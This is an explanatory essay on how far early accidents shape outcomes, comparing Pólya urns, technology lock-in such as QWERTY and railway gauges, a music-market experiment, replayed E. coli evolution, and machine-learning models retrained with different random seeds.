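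Even a little correction eventually removes the effect of early accidents if the process runs for ever. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (2025) proves this for an urn that sometimes follows Pólya's rule and sometimes a rule that also adds the opposite colour. Each colour's share goes to one half from any start, however rarely the correcting rule applies. But this can take a very long time. If 10% of draws add the opposite colour and the rest add the same colour, the urn needs 32 times as many balls to halve the average distance from one half. If only 1% of draws add the opposite colour, it needs about a million billion times as many. So a proof that a process converges is little help in forecasting where it will be by a given date, unless we also know how fast it converges.

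### Competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each also considers how many people have adopted each technology so far.

Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B one at a time, and each buyer is equally likely to prefer either. Buyers value their favourite 10 points more than its rival, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. At first, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. If the lead reaches 11, even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on the lead only grows. The same happens in reverse if B gets 11 ahead. One of them is certain to get 11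 ahead eventually, after 121 buyers on average. Before the first purchase, someone who knew everything about the technologies and the buyers' tastes, but not the order in which the buyers would arrive, could still only give each technology a 50% chance.

If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, everyone would keep buying their favourite and the market would split roughly in half. The market would also stay divided if the benefit from other adopters levelled off at 8 points, since that could never outweigh a 10-point preference. To predict lock-in, we therefore need to know whether the benefit from other adopters can exceed people's preference for their favourite, not just whether there is a benefit.

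Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the outcome once the market has locked in. In the example, a subsidy of slightly over 1 point wins back the people who prefer B when A has just reached a lead of 11, but it takes more than 40 points when the lead is 50.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. Every buyer will choose A. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 38 if everyone had chosen it. This version has no randomness and anyone could have predicted the result, so a bad outcome is not necessarily accidental. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur's earlier working paper, lists potential inefficiency and unpredictability as separate properties.

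### The keyboard dispute

David offers the QWERTY keyboard as a real case. Christopher Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jams. Remington's mechanics finished the layout after the company took on the machine in 1873. The typewriter cost $125 and sold poorly. According to David, there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon built machines that had no typebars and so didn't need QWERTY. Some had DHIATENSOR in the home row, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

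Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists found it hard to retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option. David concludes that competition had standardised the industry too early on the wrong system.

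He argues that it was the wrong system by comparing it with the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932. He reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), arguing that the Navy study was poorly designed and that August Dvorak, who served in the Navy as an efficiency expert, may have been involved in it. They preferred Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government, in which ten typists needed over a hundred hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further training than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Strong tested too few typists to settle which layout is better, but the Navy study is still too doubtful to support David's conclusion.

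Liebowitz and Margolis also make a more general argument in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They accept that the past influences the future, but distinguish this from the claim that it locks us into choices that no longer suit us. If a much better keyboard existed, employers could make money by retraining their typists, and manufacturers could make money by helping them do it. Large mistakes that people can correct should therefore attract someone who profits by correcting them, which should remove the effects of the early accidents that caused them.

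David's own figure strengthens this argument. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, most typists would have stayed long enough for their employers to recover the cost, and many could have retrained at their own expense. This weakens his explanation that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another job.

The argument is weaker for small mistakes. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and a typist types for 1,000 hours a year. A layout that is 20% faster saves 167 hours a year, so the typist recovers the retraining time in about seven months. A layout that is 2% faster saves about 20 hours a year, so recovering it takes five years. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online notebook, makes the same comparison between the discounted gain from a new technology and the cost of switching to it. The profit motive can remove a mistake that costs more than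 its correction, but a smaller mistake may last indefinitely.

Even a large gain may be missed if nobody can get it by acting alone. A driver who thinks the other side of the road is better cannot benefit by using it. Sweden moved from the left to the right in 1967, when the government switched all traffic on one day. Both sides work about equally well, so there is no large mistake to correct, and the side a country uses still depends on its history.

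Later research supports part of each position. The blog essay *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 and found no example of people persisting with an inferior product. However, a laboratory session can't easily reproduce years of acquired habit. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability theory to test accounts of QWERTY's origins and found strong support for path dependence. These findings are compatible because historical accidents can determine which of several about equally good options wins.

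In 1880, it would have been reasonable to predict that offices would end up with one standard keyboard, but much riskier to predict that it would be QWERTY.

### Eight histories of one music market

We can observe only one history of the typewriter, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran many histories of a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it, and then download it. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, or "worlds".

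In eight of these worlds, with about 700 people each, participants could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, with about 1,400 people, they saw no counts. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in this independent world. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the worlds with counts sorted them by downloads, which made popularity much more noticeable.

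Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between pairs of worlds. This difference was larger between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Songs of nearly the same quality could do very differently. But quality limited the effect of early luck, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

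*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The rise in inequality was clearer, because every influence world in the second experiment had a higher Gini coefficient than any in the first. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song gets everything.

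Researchers disagree about whether the early accidents would have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that an inferior option stays ahead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least equal to its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it without social influence, but 95% of the first arrivals happen to choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the option's popularity, 55% of them choose it. Its share then falls, which makes the next people less likely to choose it, so its share keeps falling.

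In this example, giving any weight to taste eventually brings the share back to 15%. Giving all the weight to popularity turns the market into Pólya's urn. With equal weights, the total number of people must grow about fourfold to halve the excess. If popularity gets 90% of the weight, the total must grow about a thousandfold, and someone running a short experiment could easily mistake slow correction for lock-in.

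Van de Rijt reanalysed the music data by splitting the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the quality ranking more closely than the earlier ones did. The benchmark in the table is the match he would expect if people chose on quality alone. The correlations are averages over the eight worlds.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
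|---|---|---|
| Order of songs in influence worlds | Random | By downloads |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient in influence worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Correlation with quality, earlier half | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with quality, later half | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark, later half | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Correction was therefore almost complete in the first experiment but far from complete in the second, where influence was stronger. Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because unpredictability had levelled off. However, they measured unpredictability from all downloads since the start, including the early ones that van de Rijt's later half excludes.

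He then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two pictures, texts or pieces of music. He gave the less preferred option a false lead in popularity each time, and the better option eventually overtook it in every trial. This is good evidence that popularity alone often can't keep a worse option ahead. Van de Rijt recognises that the result doesn't carry over to keyboards. A keyboard is less useful if few people can type on it, whereas a song sounds the same however few people have downloaded it.

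### When wider search removes the effect of the start

Some of the luck in the music market arose because people listened to so few songs. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In the second experiment's influence worlds, the average participant heard only 3.5 of the 48 songs, so a good song that nobody happened to try early could easily go unnoticed.

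Salganik and Watts later ran a third experiment, in which participants in the influence worlds heard 7.2 songs on average, and success seemed more predictable. They suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from being overlooked. But the evidence is thin, because there were only two influence worlds to compare, and the participants were older and had different tastes.

A landscape illustrates the general point. Each location is an option, and its height is how well that option does by the optimiser's criterion. A simple hill climber always steps to a higher neighbouring point and stops when there isn't one, so it ends up on top of whichever hill it started on. A faster or more careful climber still reaches the same summit. To find a higher one, it needs to look elsewhere, for example by starting again from a random point and keeping the best summit it has found.

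If the highest peak's basin of attraction covers a fraction b of the starting points, the chance that at least one of n climbs finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

| Share of starting points in the best basin | One climb | 20 climbs | Climbs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | over 0.999 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.88 | 44 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 46,050 |

With a 10% basin, the result of a single climb depends heavily on luck, but 44 climbs are very likely to find the higher peak. The calculation assumes that the starting points are independent and that the searcher can recognise the higher peak. If every climb starts in the same neighbourhood, a thousand climbs may be no better than one. The last row shows that even a very large search can miss the best peak if its basin is small enough.

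More search doesn't help us predict which of two equally high peaks an optimiser will choose. Suppose each peak can be reached from 10% of the starting points and all other peaks are lower. After 44 climbs from random starting points, the optimiser has a more than 99.99% chance of having found at least one of the two. If it keeps the first of them it finds, it is equally likely to choose either. If one can instead be reached from 30% of the starting points and the other from 10%, it chooses the first 75% of the time. We can confidently predict that the optimiser will end on one of the two peaks, but we can only give these odds for which one.

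Peaks don't need to be exactly equal for this to matter. If one has height 100 and the other 99.9, and the optimiser measures each with a typical error of 1, it will choose the lower peak 47% of the time. If the lower peak has height 97, that drops to about 2%. Two options therefore count as near-equal in a forecast if the difference between them is small compared with the optimiser's errors in judging them.

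### Applying the test to a particular case

The first step is to test whether an option that gets ahead by accident becomes more or less likely to gain further ground, by comparing its share of new choices with its share of past choices. If a leader has 70% of past choices and 80% of new ones, its lead is growing, but if it has only 60% of new ones, its lead is shrinking. The comparison is worth repeating at several sizes of lead, because a market may correct small leads and reinforce large ones.

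The next step is to count the near-equal optima. If there is only one good option and the optimiser searches widely, early accidents probably won't matter much. If there are several, forecasters should either predict the group as a whole or divide the probability among its members. People tend to undercount the options because the winning one is familiar and nobody has developed the others.

The effort and expense of switching limit how large a mistake can survive, but only if the people who bear them also get the benefit. When they don't, we need to ask whether anyone can get them all to move together. We also need to ask whether switching is getting harder. A small subsidy is enough to cause a switch early in Arthur's market, but later no realistic subsidy may be.

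The final test is whether a late correction is possible. Someone must still be able to see the mistake, and have both a reason and the means to fix it. Some outcomes leave nobody in that position, and extinction through AI would be the extreme case.

Railway gauges are a useful test case. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, the feedback is reinforcing because a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use it. In the nineteenth century, most railways in the American South had rails five feet apart, while the usual gauge in the North was about three inches narrower. Neither width was much better than the other. Changing was fairly cheap, since crews only had to move one rail, but a company that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In 1886, the Southern companies agreed to change together and converted over 11,000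 miles of track in about two days. Someone applying the test in 1860 could have made a good case that the country would end up with a single gauge, but could not have predicted which one from the merits of the two widths.

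## Compare with evolution run many times over

Biologists can rerun evolution, at least with microbes, whereas nobody can rerun the history of American railway gauges. Natural selection is an optimiser because it moves a population towards variants that leave more descendants. A mutation spreads if it helps its carriers now, regardless of what improvements it might make possible later. Selection therefore resembles the simple hill climber that only steps upwards, although a large population tries many neighbouring points at once. A helpful mutation can also disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry it.

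### Gould, Conway Morris and the width of the outcome class

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that he described two versions of the experiment. In one, life restarts from exactly the same conditions. In the other, it restarts with a trivial detail changed. The two versions can give different results, because a process with no randomness would repeat itself exactly from the same start, but a tiny change might still lead to a different outcome.

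The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, in *Evolution* (2010), argues that evolution is remarkably predictable because separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions. By his count, flight evolved at least twice, and quite possibly four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that gave rise to birds. In an earlier book he wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

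Part of the dispute comes from how broadly each side defines an outcome. Gould means one species with a particular body, while Conway Morris means any animal that does a certain job in a similar way. A replay that produced flying reptiles and no humans would be consistent with both views. The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and tongue and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. They have converged if the outcome is "extracts grubs from wood", but not if it is "has the tools of a woodpecker".

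Biologists also disagree about how often the wider classes recur, and a list of examples can't settle it. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never grew them. Elephants, chameleons and octopuses each evolved only once. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports a more systematic attempt by the biologist Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23 tend to be older, so some may have had further origins that left no trace.

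### Twelve populations from one clone

In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria grow back a hundredfold. That takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria reproduce without sex and never mix with another population, so any differences between populations must come from new mutations and whether they spread. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can restart evolution from any of these points. By August 2023, the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, or LTEE, had passed 77,000 generations.

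Fitness here means how fast a population grows in direct competition with its ancestor. In all twelve populations, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, along similar curves. Other outcomes recurred less often, according to the review by Blount and colleagues.

| Outcome | Populations |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 of 12 |
| A much higher mutation rate | 6 of 12 |
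| Ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present | 1 of 12 |
| Same complete set of mutations as another population | 0 of 12 |

Helpful mutations occurred in many of the same genes in different populations, but rarely at the same DNA letter. Most populations have very similar fitness, but small differences have persisted, which suggests they are climbing different fitness peaks. These differences become considerable when researchers give the populations other foods.

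### Telling adaptation, chance and history apart

In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each of the twelve populations at generation 2,000. They started three new populations from each clone and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of glucose.

A change in the average of all 36 populations is adaptation. Differences among three populations with the same founder come from chance, because they began alike. Differences between the averages of these groups come from both their founders' histories and chance. If the variance within groups is 3, chance alone gives the group averages a variance of 1, so only variance above 1 counts as history.

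The founding bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants had nearly the same fitness. Chance and history still had much more influence on cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness. A second experiment in a different environment showed the same contrast. A forecaster who could predict the fitness of these bacteria could therefore still have been wrong about their size.

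In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014), Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues found a similar split in yeast. They took 64 closely related strains and evolved ten populations of each for 500 generations. Strains that started with lower fitness gained more, and starting fitness predicted the gain well. But they also sequenced 104 evolved clones and found that the founding strain did not constrain which mutations followed.

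Early differences in fitness between populations fade because a helpful mutation helps less in a cell that is already fitter. This works like correction in a feedback system, and it happens whichever mutations each population acquires.

The review by Blount and colleagues covers 51 studies of 17 species. In most of them, replicate populations changed in broadly the same direction, and the changes were most similar in fitness and less similar in other traits and in the genes. There were exceptions. In one experiment, five populations of algae under raised carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

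Founders with longer separate histories also converge less completely. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* found that both old and recent history affect fitness, but that only recent history creates predictable patterns. Agreement between close relatives therefore doesn't prove that only one good solution exists, because their shared past may have narrowed the options. For example, *Anolis* lizards evolved similar sets of body types on four Caribbean islands, but day geckos evolved a different set on Indian Ocean islands with apparently similar opportunities.

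### Many mechanisms near one optimum

It may seem odd that organisms can perform so similarly while differing so much inside. One might expect a mechanism close to its best possible performance to need exact settings. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, show why it often doesn't. Near the optimum, performance is approximately

F = F_max − ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …).

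Each d is a deviation from the best setting along one independent combination of the mechanism's parameters, and each λ measures how sharply performance falls in that direction. If an organism can tolerate a loss of 0.005 units of performance, it can deviate by up to 0.01 where λ is 100 and by up to 1 where λ is 0.01.

In a model of three kinds of neuron that produce a feeding rhythm in crabs, the values of λ differ by a factor of about ten billion. Some combinations of parameters must therefore change about 100,000 times as much as others to have the same effect on the rhythm.

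Variation in how light receptors are arranged does little harm in the human eye but much more in an insect's. Bauer and colleagues compared 1,141 receptors on a regular lattice with the same number at random positions. The lattice captured only slightly more information, so the rather disorderly human retina can still be close to optimal. In an insect's compound eye, the distance between receptors also sets the size of each lens, so disorder would blur the image. Insect eyes are almost as regular as crystals.

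These are calculations on models, using measures of performance that the researchers chose. They show that systems can differ and still perform near the optimum, but they don't show that evolution reached it.

Together with the laboratory replays, they suggest that traits under strong selection converge, while traits that matter little to selection still reflect chance and history. For a forecast, this means describing the outcome class by what the optimiser selects for. It was safe to predict that Travisano's bacteria would grow well on maltose, but not that their cells would be a certain size.

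### A large benefit that only one population found

The medium in Lenski's flasks also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. A cell that could do so would have a large food supply to itself. Yet this ability took about 31,000 generations to appear in one population, which later grew several-fold. The other eleven still lacked it after 65,000 generations. The rule seems to predict that all twelve should have evolved it.

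The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by thawing cells from 16 points in the successful population's history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. If the first explanation were right, early and late cells should have been equally likely to evolve the ability. But only cells from generation 20,000 or later produced citrate users, and even those did so rarely.

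Blount also searched 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and found no citrate users. One flask would take about 46 years to produce that many cells.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. It would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped much more, and their carriers would have outcompeted any citrate users. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000 made it slightly useful again, when competition had eased. The first weak citrate users could then survive long enough to pick up the mutations that made citrate use highly useful.

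The rule needs a correction because selection responds to the advantage each step brings when it becomes available. The size of the final benefit is therefore a poor guide to convergence if the first steps bring little or nothing. Another laboratory later obtained bacteria that could use citrate much sooner by selecting strongly for that ability, and they had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes the debate that followed as more about semantics than science. The two results are compatible because the second laboratory had made the early steps much more advantageous.

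Conway Morris accepts that the accident was genuine but calls it "of only parochial relevance". He says that most other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. He is right if the outcome class is "some bacterium feeds on citrate". But predicting whether one particular flask would contain citrate users by 2010 would have required taking the accident into account.

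Predictions also depend on the time horizon. The twelve populations together had one success in roughly 750,000 generations, not counting those after the success. At a constant rate, a single population would have about an 8% chance of success in 65,000 generations, and would need 1.7 million generations, or 700 years of daily transfers, for a 90% chance. This estimate is crude because it rests on one event and the replays show that the rate changed. Still, a prediction that every population will eventually succeed could be true but useless for planning. Fossils of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, show longer delays. Blount describes two innovations that appeared 22 and 33 million years after the spines they required, although each then evolved several times.

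### Explanations that replays overturned

After more than 10,000 generations alongside the citrate users, the cells that couldn't use citrate died out in that population. The researchers suspected that a better citrate user had evolved and made the extinction inevitable. They restarted the population twenty times from a sample taken within 500 generations of the extinction and twenty times from one several thousand generations older, and the cells that couldn't use citrate survived in all forty replays.

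In another of the twelve populations, the lineage that eventually took over tended to win again in replays, even though it had been less fit than its rival at generation 500. Its genes left it more able to benefit from later mutations, so anyone predicting the winner from fitness at that point would have picked the wrong lineage. Its lower fitness also made its victory look like luck, so a convincing explanation of why something happened is weak evidence about whether it would happen again.

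### From flasks to other systems

Evolution is more likely to repeat itself in Lenski's flasks because the populations are large. Each flask holds about 500 million cells at the end of the day, so a mutation that occurs in one new cell in 100 million appears about five times a day. In a population of 1,000, it would take 100,000 generations to appear on average. The conditions also stay constant, so the fitness peaks stay in the same place. Populations that perform alike on glucose may still differ on another food. Likewise, systems that have performed similarly so far may behave differently in untested conditions.

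Results from less uniform conditions are mixed. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that history restricted how *E. coli* diversified. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* describes bacteria that adapted in strikingly parallel ways even though the value of many mutations depended on earlier ones. Both can be true because, if nearly every population acquires the same first mutation, a second one that depends on it can be just as repeatable. In the wild, guppies without predators and lizards on narrow perches have also evolved in repeatable ways, but biologists have completed only a few such experiments.

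Evolution's lack of foresight is the hardest feature to carry over. An engineer who wanted *E. coli* to feed on citrate could insert a suitable transporter gene and skip the 20,000 generations of preparation. A barrier that stops blind selection may therefore not stop a planner. But at least two distinct families of citrate plasmid exist in nature, and we could not predict which one the engineer would use just from knowing her goal.

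## Compare with machine-learning models trained many times over

Researchers can repeat the training of an AI model even more exactly than biologists can repeat evolution in a flask. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. The training program feeds in text, and after each token (a word or part of a word) the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual next token, so a probability of 25% means a loss of 2 bits. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Developers usually follow this pretraining with post-training on sample answers, human preferences or rewards. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so researchers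 can run a replay test by changing only the seed.

### Forecasting the loss from smaller models

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models falls smoothly as developers add weights, data or computation. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and researchers estimate a, b and c from small models. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose that c is 1.2 bits, b is 0.1, and the smallest model has a loss of 2 bits. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes 21% of the part above 1.2. The next two models have losses of 1.84 and 1.70, and the law predicts 1.52 for a model with 10,000 times the computation of the smallest.

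OpenAI made a forecast like this for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began. GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code was very close to the forecast. OpenAI published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders could not check the forecast beforehand.

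The loss is predictable partly because it averages over a huge amount of text, so luck on single tokens cancels out. Training also pushes the loss down whatever the starting weights. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of five small models with nine new seeds each. Training generally went much the same way across the 45 runs, though a few were outliers.

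### From loss to abilities

People usually want to know whether a model will be able to write software or answer medical questions, rather than what its loss will be. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on some coding problems well, but it also reported a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Such forecasts have remained difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that task scores are usually noisier than the loss or take more computation to fit. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and each wrong answer at most 25%, while a larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer (1.32 bits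 rather than 1.74) but gets the question wrong.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that task scores usually followed no predictable law. Some went up and down, some showed no trend, and some jumped suddenly.

Random seeds explain some of the sudden jumps in ability as models get larger. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network at each size might see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth rise, depending on the seed.

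If successful training runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, raising the share of successes from 40% to 60% raises the average score from 39% to 56%, but the most common score changes from 5% to 90%. A forecast for a single run should give the probability of success and the expected score if it succeeds, because hardly any run will score near the average.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. They gave each copy new random weights in its last layers, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the model with half a billion weights split into two clusters, while the copies of a model three times as large all learned to answer in the right format. Adding more questions to the mix also removed the split. This method takes less compute than repeating all of pretraining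 but only approximates it, and the models are small. Still, the results suggest that luck matters most when a model is only just able to learn an ability.

### Do different models form the same picture of the world?

Models might converge internally even if their scores are hard to predict. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as models improve, their representations grow more alike, even between text models and image models, because they all approach the same statistical picture of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested it by checking whether different models place similar data points close together.

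*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what the representations converge to. Others doubt how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues suspected that larger models score higher partly because of how similarity is measured. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck, as in the optimiser's curse.

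Gröger's team shuffled the data to see how much similarity between models arises by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after correcting for this, the increase in similarity with model size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. It remained for measures that compare only which points are near neighbours. So as models get larger, they become more alike in which pictures they place close together, such as a cat and a lynx, without becoming much more alike in how far apart they place them.

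Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for picking the best match across layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the whole arrangement converges would remain an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as the same. The standard can be loose enough that nearly any two models agree, or strict enough that hardly any do. Biologists arguing about replaying evolution had the same trouble deciding how wide to make the outcome class.

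Even if models had similar representations, they might behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found them similar mainly in how they process the input, and much less in the steps that turn it into an answer. By one measure, untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper therefore attributes the similarity that remains after training to the networks' common design and shared patterns in their training data.

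### Do their preferences converge?

A claim about what AI systems will want needs evidence about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured how strongly various language models favour different outcomes, and expressed each model's preferences as numbers called utilities. Larger models had more strongly correlated utilities, including across model families. The team suggests this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping data.

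If this explanation of the cause is right, these models are not independent replays. They are like the closely related lizards that evolved similar bodies on neighbouring islands. A model trained on quite different data might end up with other preferences.

Later work complicates the trend but doesn't test it directly. A single list of utilities assumes that a model has one ranking, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings often predicts a model's choices better. It also compared two models from Google's Gemma family on dilemmas about whom to sacrifice, and found that their overall rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

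*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different companies' models weigh moral considerations differently, and that more capable models differ more from a sample of American adults. The samples were small, and even if the result holds up, models could be becoming more alike as they move away from the average American.

Post-training may not remove differences from pretraining. Developers often train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use those scores to train the main model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that these scores partly depend on which language model the reward model started from. Two companies that start from different language models could therefore use the same human judgements and still train their models towards somewhat different behaviour.

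The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found is evidence that models built in similar ways converge, but much weaker evidence that intelligence itself leads to particular preferences.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen published the classic demonstration of divergence in 2020. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretraining and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples similar to the training examples, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

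The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two contain the same words. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In ordinary examples, a rule based on shared words and a rule based on grammar nearly always give the same answer, so training did little to favour either.

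Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification and found it in medical imaging, computer vision and language processing. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but differ elsewhere. One of their examples is the standard epidemic model, in which the number of cases at first grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.2 and 0.1 a day therefore give the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.4, but 80% of people eventually catch the disease with the first pair and 37% with the second. We can't predict which of these will happen from the early data alone, even if the model fits them perfectly.

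Models with the same average score can differ in which questions they get right, even among ordinary questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which models trained with two different seeds both reach 60% accuracy, but only 20% of their predictions overlap, the minimum possible when both score 60%.

Seeds still matter in newer models, which are much larger than BERT. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models with 3 billion weights improve if training starts with an artificial language of brackets. Across three seeds, models trained without the brackets averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks. Starting with brackets raised the average by nearly 2 points for every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

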